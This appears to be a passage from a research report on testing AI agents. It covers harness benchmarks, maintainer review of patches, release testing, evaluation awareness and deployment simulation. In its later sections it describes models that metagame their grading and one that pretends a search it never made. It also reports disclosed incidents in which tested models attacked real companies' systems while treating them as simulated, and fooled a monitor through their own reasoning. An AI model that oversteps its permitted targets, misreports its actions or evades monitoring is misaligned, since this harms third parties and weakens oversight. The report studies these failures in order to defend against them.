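|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 81.5 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Hermes | 80.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 82.2 |
| Claude Code | 78.3 | 81.4 | 66.7 | 80.5 |
| OpenCode | 69.1 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| OpenClaw | 78.0 | 58.2 | 72.5 | 78.9 |

Opus 4.8 has both the highest and lowest scores in the table, depending on the harness. DuMate came first with every model, by 1 to 4 points. That lead is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, because people bring DuMate the kind of work it handles well, and Baidu has had the chance to improve it on similar requests.

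Niu and colleagues also added misleading files, such as outdated copies and versions with conflicting numbers. With Opus 4.8 and the most clutter, Hermes lost 20 points, Claude Code 19, OpenCode 10, OpenClaw 9 and DuMate 2. Claude Code went from 1.6 points ahead of OpenCode to 6.5 points behind. A company with messy shared folders could therefore choose the wrong agent if it relied on a test that used tidy folders.

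Some failures had little to do with the difficulty of the work. In one run, DuMate had to produce 20 slides and an inspection report. It made the slides, then spent the rest of its 30 minutes checking whether text overflowed by a few pixels, and never exported the slides.

DuMateBench's requests are less realistic than its files. If a user first asks for a sales chart and later adds that it should exclude returns, step 3 combines the two messages into one request. The agent in the original session had to work without the second message or think to ask about returns. Step 4 also removes unclear requests, which AlphaEval deliberately keeps. DuMateBench is therefore a better test of handling messy files and unreliable tools than of working out what a user wants.

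### Passing the tests and passing review

METR has the most direct evidence on whether people accept work that passes a benchmark. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

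The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

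Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the bug or broke other code, problems that better tests might have caught. Models with similar test results could also differ in code quality. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing patches from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

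This doesn't mean that every benchmark score should be halved. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. All five models are more than a year old, and it is unclear whether the gap has been growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

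On other benchmarks, scores may instead be too low. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects often check for one particular change rather than every valid solution, so they can reject good work. METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked, but those issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for such tests.

Studies of real use have problems too. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), newer models seem to speed up software developers, unlike the early-2025 models in its first trial. The size of the effect is unclear because some developers refused to take part in the follow-up or kept some of their work out of it, which METR thinks made the speed-up look smaller than it was. Randomized trials need participants who accept that they may have to work without AI, and fewer people will accept this as AI becomes more useful.

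### Short runs and human checks

Companies can get good results from an unreliable agent if they limit what it does alone. The largest study of this practice is by Pan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 306 practitioners and made 20 detailed case studies. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, summarize the results:

- 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before a person steps in.
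- 70% use an existing model with prompts instead of training its weights.
- 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Errors have less time to accumulate in a short run. An agent with a 1% chance of making an uncorrected, run-ending error at each step would complete about 37% of 100-step runs but 90% of ten-step runs. However, an agent limited to ten steps before a person steps in is used differently from the agents tested in AlphaEval, where Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 46 turns per task without human intervention. A company with a ten-step limit needs to know how often a person can fix the agent's work and how long that takes, and AlphaEval doesn't measure either.

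Ritchie and colleagues see the limits as a sign of real weaknesses in the models. In December 2025, they tested agents on 150 customer-support tasks in Corecraft, Surge's simulated shop, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. In one task, a customer asks for a graphics card and adds, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." She is explaining how to find her account, but GPT-5 took it as an instruction to change the name. Requiring approval for account changes would prevent this error, but a step limit wouldn't, because an agent can change a name in its first few steps.

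Runs may be short for reasons other than weak models. A task may need only a few steps, or a regulator may require a person to approve the result. Pan and colleagues' figures describe agents built on models from 2025 or earlier, and companies may have allowed longer runs since then. Of the three figures, the one on human evaluation fits best with AlphaEval's newer survey, in which most companies still had no dedicated testers.

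### When the harness changes and the model doesn't

Users often blame the model when a coding agent gets worse after an update. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness alone can change an agent's performance. They ran Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server so that nobody could update it, and tested each of 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

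The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest had the top score. The two runs of a release gave the same result on 87.7% of tasks. With that much disagreement between runs, chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about 10 percentage points. The actual spread was 16, so some releases were probably better than others, but 50 tasks are too few to identify them reliably.

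Months of engineering may have achieved something despite the lack of a trend. The developers may have designed later releases for newer Qwen models. Every run also had a ten-minute limit, which could hurt later releases more because they took 18% more turns. Some of the work, such as translating the interface, had nothing to do with fixing bugs.

The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000. One update, released a day after the previous one, raised token use by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. It rewrote the search tools and changed how tool output is presented to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the code works, not how a model behaves with it.

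Declines most often followed changes to context management or to the code that communicates with the model. They were less common after changes to security features and extensions. These are correlations over 35 releases of one product, but they suggest that a team with a small testing budget should spend it first on context management and the code that communicates with the model.

Other harnesses change just as fast. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Codex averaged 12 releases a week and OpenCode 18. At that rate, the version of Codex used in a test is about 50 releases old after a month. Most such tools update themselves or prompt users to update, so a published result should include the harness version as well as the model.

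### Adding tools and subagents

An update can make an agent worse at old tasks even when it only adds features. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving agents a growing set of tools, written procedures or specialist subagents, starting with the most commonly needed. After each addition, the agents attempted the new tasks and all the earlier ones, and they still had everything they needed for the earlier tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-5.

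In the researchers' summary, the largest loss on earlier tasks, as a share of earlier performance, was 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more procedures and 34.7% with more subagents. The paper's overview gives larger losses of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the sizes are uncertain. The 34.7% loss comes from tasks based on Agents' Last Exam, where Codex passed only about three of 63 tasks, so very few tasks may account for it.

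On the business tasks, agents with the whole collection of tools passed 30.2%, compared with 26.0% when they had only the tools each task was supposed to need. They also used almost three times as many tokens. A company that looked only at the average pass rate would see an improvement and could miss the customers whose requests had stopped working.

The trajectories suggest what goes wrong. The lead agent stopped calling some of the subagents that had helped it succeed before. This was more common than sending work to new, irrelevant subagents. In the address task, for example, an agent that gained a marketing specialist might still update the record but no longer call the specialist that sends the confirmation.

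An agent that keeps notes from past work can also change without any update from its developer. On the business tasks, the best memory system raised the success rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. On the tasks from Agents' Last Exam, simply storing past trajectories lowered the rate from 12.2% to 7.9%. Testing an agent with an empty memory therefore may not predict how well it will work after customers have used it for six months.

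### Testing a live system

Since the agent, its users and its tools all change, a company has to keep testing after release. The table compares five common methods.

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Before a release, the new version attempts past failures that the team has rebuilt as test tasks | Known failures that return; higher costs | Failures that nobody has seen yet |
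| Shadow run | The new version receives copies of live requests, but its actions have no effect | Crashes, higher costs and different decisions on current requests | How customers and other systems would have responded |
| Staged release | A small share of users gets the new version first | Frequent, visible faults, before they reach everyone | Rare faults and late complaints |
| A/B test | The company assigns users at random to the old or new version | Differences in average results that the update caused | Small differences, unless there is a lot of traffic; anything the company doesn't measure |
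| Trajectory monitoring | A program or model reads the records of live runs | Loops, skipped steps and forbidden actions | Facts that aren't in the record |

*Regression tests* need a copy of the situation before the failure. If an agent has changed the wrong Ana Ruiz's address, the team saves the ticket and both customer records as they were before the run, much as Niu and colleagues cut their sessions, and writes a grader that checks both records. The team shouldn't require every test to pass every time, because an agent that passes each of 50 tests 90% of the time will pass all 50 in only about one attempt out of 200. It is better to run the old and new versions several times each and compare their success rates, pass^k and costs. Even a small set of such tests would probably have caught the 52% rise in Qwen Code's token use.

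A *shadow run* uses today's requests, so it can reveal problems that old tests don't cover. It works best for the first decision in a run, such as which customer record to open. After that, the shadow version's conditions start to differ from real use. If it asks Ana Ruiz for her postcode, nobody answers, because she is talking to the live version. If it tries to update her record, the company has to block the change or apply it to a copy, which may behave differently from the real database.

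In a *staged release*, the new version acts on real requests, so its mistakes have consequences. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a day and the new version sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong customer. If the company gives it 1% of a day's requests, all of them refunds, there is a 90% chance that the fault doesn't occur. With 10% of the requests, the chance is still 37%. When the fault does occur, the company learns of it only if someone complains or checks the payment. The company also needs to be able to restore the old version and any stored data that the new version has changed.

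An *A/B test* runs two versions at the same time, so changes in season, prices or customers from one month to the next don't distort the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 90% to 92%, a company needs about 3,200 requests for each version. It should assign each customer to one version, because assigning requests separately could switch versions in the middle of a conversation. If an update changes the model, the prompt and the search tool together, the test can show that the update helped but not which change was responsible. The result also depends on how the company defines success. If it counts satisfied customers, a version that gives refunds too freely could score higher.

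*Trajectory monitoring* can cover every run, including those that nobody complains about. Its main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs contain a harmful action, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless runs. It will flag 18 harmful runs and about 200 harmless ones, so only about one in 12 flagged runs will contain a real problem. Fixed rules, such as requiring an identity check before any refund, produce fewer false alarms but catch only what someone thought to forbid. No monitor can detect that an agent should have called the courier if neither the ticket nor the database mentions a parcel.

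The methods work best in sequence. A team can start with the regression tests and a shadow run, because neither puts customers at risk, then release the new version to a few users and expand that group into an A/B test. The team keeps monitoring throughout and adds a regression test for each new failure it finds.

### Comparing test scores with live results

AlphaEval and DuMateBench test agents on realistic tasks, but neither compares its scores with how the same agents do in live use. A company that runs A/B tests could make that comparison. For each release, it would record the internal test score before launch and the change in live success afterward. It could then calculate how well the scores predict the changes.

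This would take time, because with ten releases the correlation has to exceed 0.63 before the company can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. The releases also have to differ enough in quality. A test like the one for Qwen Code, with 50 tasks and two runs, has a chance error of about 2.5 points, so it can't rank releases whose true success rates differ by only a point or two. The company would also have to launch some versions that scored badly, at least to a few users. Otherwise it can't find out whether they do worse in use.

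The same data could help settle the disagreement between the environment view and the production view. The company could score the same releases on a plain version of its test and on a more realistic version with cluttered folders, vague requests and failing tools. If the realistic scores predict live results better, more work on the simulation is worthwhile. If both predict them equally badly, the test is probably missing something else, such as what customers consider a good answer.

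## When a test is mistaken for real use, or real use for a test

A company can A/B test a new version only when it is willing to give that version to some of its customers. Until then it depends on pre-release tests, which a model can often recognise from their contents. The model may then behave differently than it would in production. A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test and act as if its actions had no real consequences. In 2026, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

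### How researchers measure test awareness

Suppose a tester builds the environment for the address task in a hurry. The database contains only two customers, both named Ana Ruiz, and neither has ever ordered anything. Their email addresses use a domain that doesn't exist, one tool is named "submit_final_answer", and nobody replies when the agent asks a question. A model could infer from any of these details that the ticket isn't real.

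Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured test awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete trajectories to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, for statements that it was being tested. Finally, they searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. The table gives the percentage of trajectories with a positive result.

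| Trajectories | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The copies relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 identified every SWE-bench trajectory as a test, but its reasoning during those tasks never mentioned being tested.

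The 26.8% for scheming tests also comes mostly from one of the 15 tests. That test accounts for more than half of the trajectories, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of that test's trajectories. In eight of the other tests, the model never mentioned being tested.

GPT-5.2 mistook about one in 19 real conversations for a test, mostly when users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A model that took fewer precautions whenever it suspected a test would therefore be less careful with some real users.

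Newer models seem to show more awareness that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's November system card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6 Astra had already mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, according to the news site Transformer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. It also found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5 that the model didn't always put into words.

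Counting such statements can underestimate or overestimate how often a model is aware of being tested. Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the count. A change in wording can also raise the count. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that the count rose about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, and attributes this mainly to more refusals and a change in how they were phrased.

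### Whether awareness changes behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may have better judgement, or it may have recognised the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that Astra's awareness of being tested limited the value of Apollo's tests.

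In Williams and colleagues' study, a monitoring model rated how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 51 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward-hacking tests and below 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, so they can't show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it hadn't thought about the grading.

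Rerunning a model after changing what it believes gives stronger evidence. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had attacked a real company's system during a test. The researchers restarted the run at the point where the model had originally recognised the company and stopped. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the system was real, the model stopped in every rerun. It stopped in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that everything was simulated.

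A model's belief about whether it is in a test can change its behaviour a great deal, and here the model behaved worse when it thought it was in one. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model behaves well only because it suspects someone is watching. Test awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in production.

### Tests built from production data

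One way to avoid the signs of a test is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*:

1. They take random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to each message.
2. A program removes account details and other identifying information.
3. The new model writes the next response, in place of the old one.
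4. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Graders label each response for known kinds, and the resulting rates become the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecast.

Like deployment simulation, DuMateBench cuts real sessions just before a request, but it rewrites the request and measures how well agents do the work. Deployment simulation leaves the conversation unchanged and estimates how often a model will misbehave.

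The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones to be tests. The audit would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

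In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases. A set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, did so in seven. Three of the six cases the prompts missed involved extremism, where no model failed on any of them, so they gave no prediction.

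A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better on the study's main measure than assuming every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, when the true rate was 35.2. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setup and the real one, while changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the production setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Even a perfect copy would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

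### Regenerating an agent's actions

Those forecasts cover ChatGPT conversations and exclude Codex. An agent's session is harder to continue with a new model because the result of each action depends on files and services that have since changed. If the new model reads record 4417, the record may already contain the new address. Letting an unreleased model act on the live database would risk the damage that the test should predict.

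Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, write the tool responses. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four sources of information:

- the original session, so that a repeated call could get the same result or the same failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
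- a database of calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A detector, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

This shows that one detector couldn't tell the two apart, and a newer model might do better. The researchers also used only sessions for which they had the full state of the code, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. A convincing response can still be wrong, and the original session helps less the further the new model departs from it.

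The method passed another check, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools and misbehaved about as often as it had in the real sessions. OpenAI has since included forecasts from internal Codex sessions in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Outside testers don't have private logs, but they can test a model in the harness that customers use. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Testers can also start from public conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when they used recent private data. It is unclear whether a public collection of agent sessions would work as well.

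### Tested models that reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents covering seven runs. The models were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the internal research model. Each had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, open to the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against cyberattacks.

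During one run, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Its reasoning described tool results as simulated in 72% of cases, clearly treated them as real in 1%, and did not address whether they were real in 27%. Anthropic showed each result, without the rest of the context, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems.

The false statement about internet access gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation, but the fresh copies had not read it. That statement also can't explain why stronger signs that the systems were real didn't make the model act outside the test less often. When the researchers added such signs in reruns from one decision point, the share in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its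 original plan every time only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns.

The harness may also have affected what Mythos 5 said about its situation. The researchers paused the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early in the run, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This share fell to almost zero after the harness first compacted the context, then rose to about 40% after the second compaction. A long-running agent's statements about the consequences of its work may therefore depend partly on what is kept when its context is summarized.

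The other models made different mistakes. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it was dealing with as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Stronger signs that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%. The early version of Opus 4.6 also took its targets to be part of the exercise. Recognizing real systems more reliably would not have prevented every incident, because an agent also has to identify what it has permission to do.

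In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three cases. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. After the longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Before publishing these conclusions, Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incident disclosures had made the company less certain.

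Other organisations have had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Meta confirmed a case that CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express described one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Testers had deliberately given it internet access, so fixing the configuration error would not have prevented that incident.

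### Why models may expect a simulation

Anthropic found no single cause for the bias, but training may contribute to it. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the website or program wasn't real. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks in which a defect made the intended solution impossible.

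Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. One practised on tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as tasks with an impossible goal that reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a halfway point with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

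The address task could have a version like this, where neither the ticket nor the database contains the postcode. The agent would earn a reward for reporting the problem, but not for inventing a postcode or using the other Ana Ruiz's.

### Realism and isolation

The closer a test environment is to production, the more testers can learn about an agent, but the more harm the agent can do if isolation fails. In a crude mock, the invented customers and tools have few real counterparts. A realistic test of the address task might use working mail software and plausible email addresses, so if a tester forgets to disconnect the software, a stranger could receive a message about someone else's account. The fictional company in Opus 4.7's test had nearly the same name as the real company that the model attacked.

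Tests of dangerous abilities could do even more damage, because testers remove safeguards and allow long runs in order to find out the most a model can do. Several designs can reduce the risk without making the test much less realistic.

A test can use copies of live services instead of connecting to them. Deployment simulation, for example, takes the situation from production but simulates most tool responses. Read-only access to live services is a compromise, because the agent can't change anything but its requests could still leak private information. A shadow run could also have effects outside the test if the company fails to block one of the new version's actions.

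**Isolation should not depend on the model.** The network should block outside connections whatever is written in the prompt. Before each run, the harness can test this by trying to reach an outside address, and cancel the run if it connects. Anthropic now has monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But it detected the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Checking each run both with and without the reasoning would be safer.

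**Clear limits and a way to stop.** Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it could use made it stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest item in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A harness can repeat the reminder before risky actions in both tests and production, so the reminder needn't reveal a test. The harness should also let the agent give up. When researchers offered the internal research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took it in every rerun that started from the point where its target went offline. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the evaluation harness kept the run going.

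These measures limit the damage from a careless model, but testers still need to find out whether a newer model is less careless. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in a simulation and had another model try to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they correctly stated in their reasoning that the environment was simulated. The results therefore can't show whether these two models would have held back on a real system.

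To learn more about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers could run each task in two isolated versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one rebuilt from real sessions. A model that causes more harm in the obvious test is acting as if harm is allowed in a simulation, and might do the same on a real system that it mistakes for a test. If it causes more harm in the realistic version, ordinary tests are making it look safer than it is. Equal rates would be reassuring only if the model had not recognised the realistic version as a test, so testers would also have to measure how aware it was of being tested in each version.
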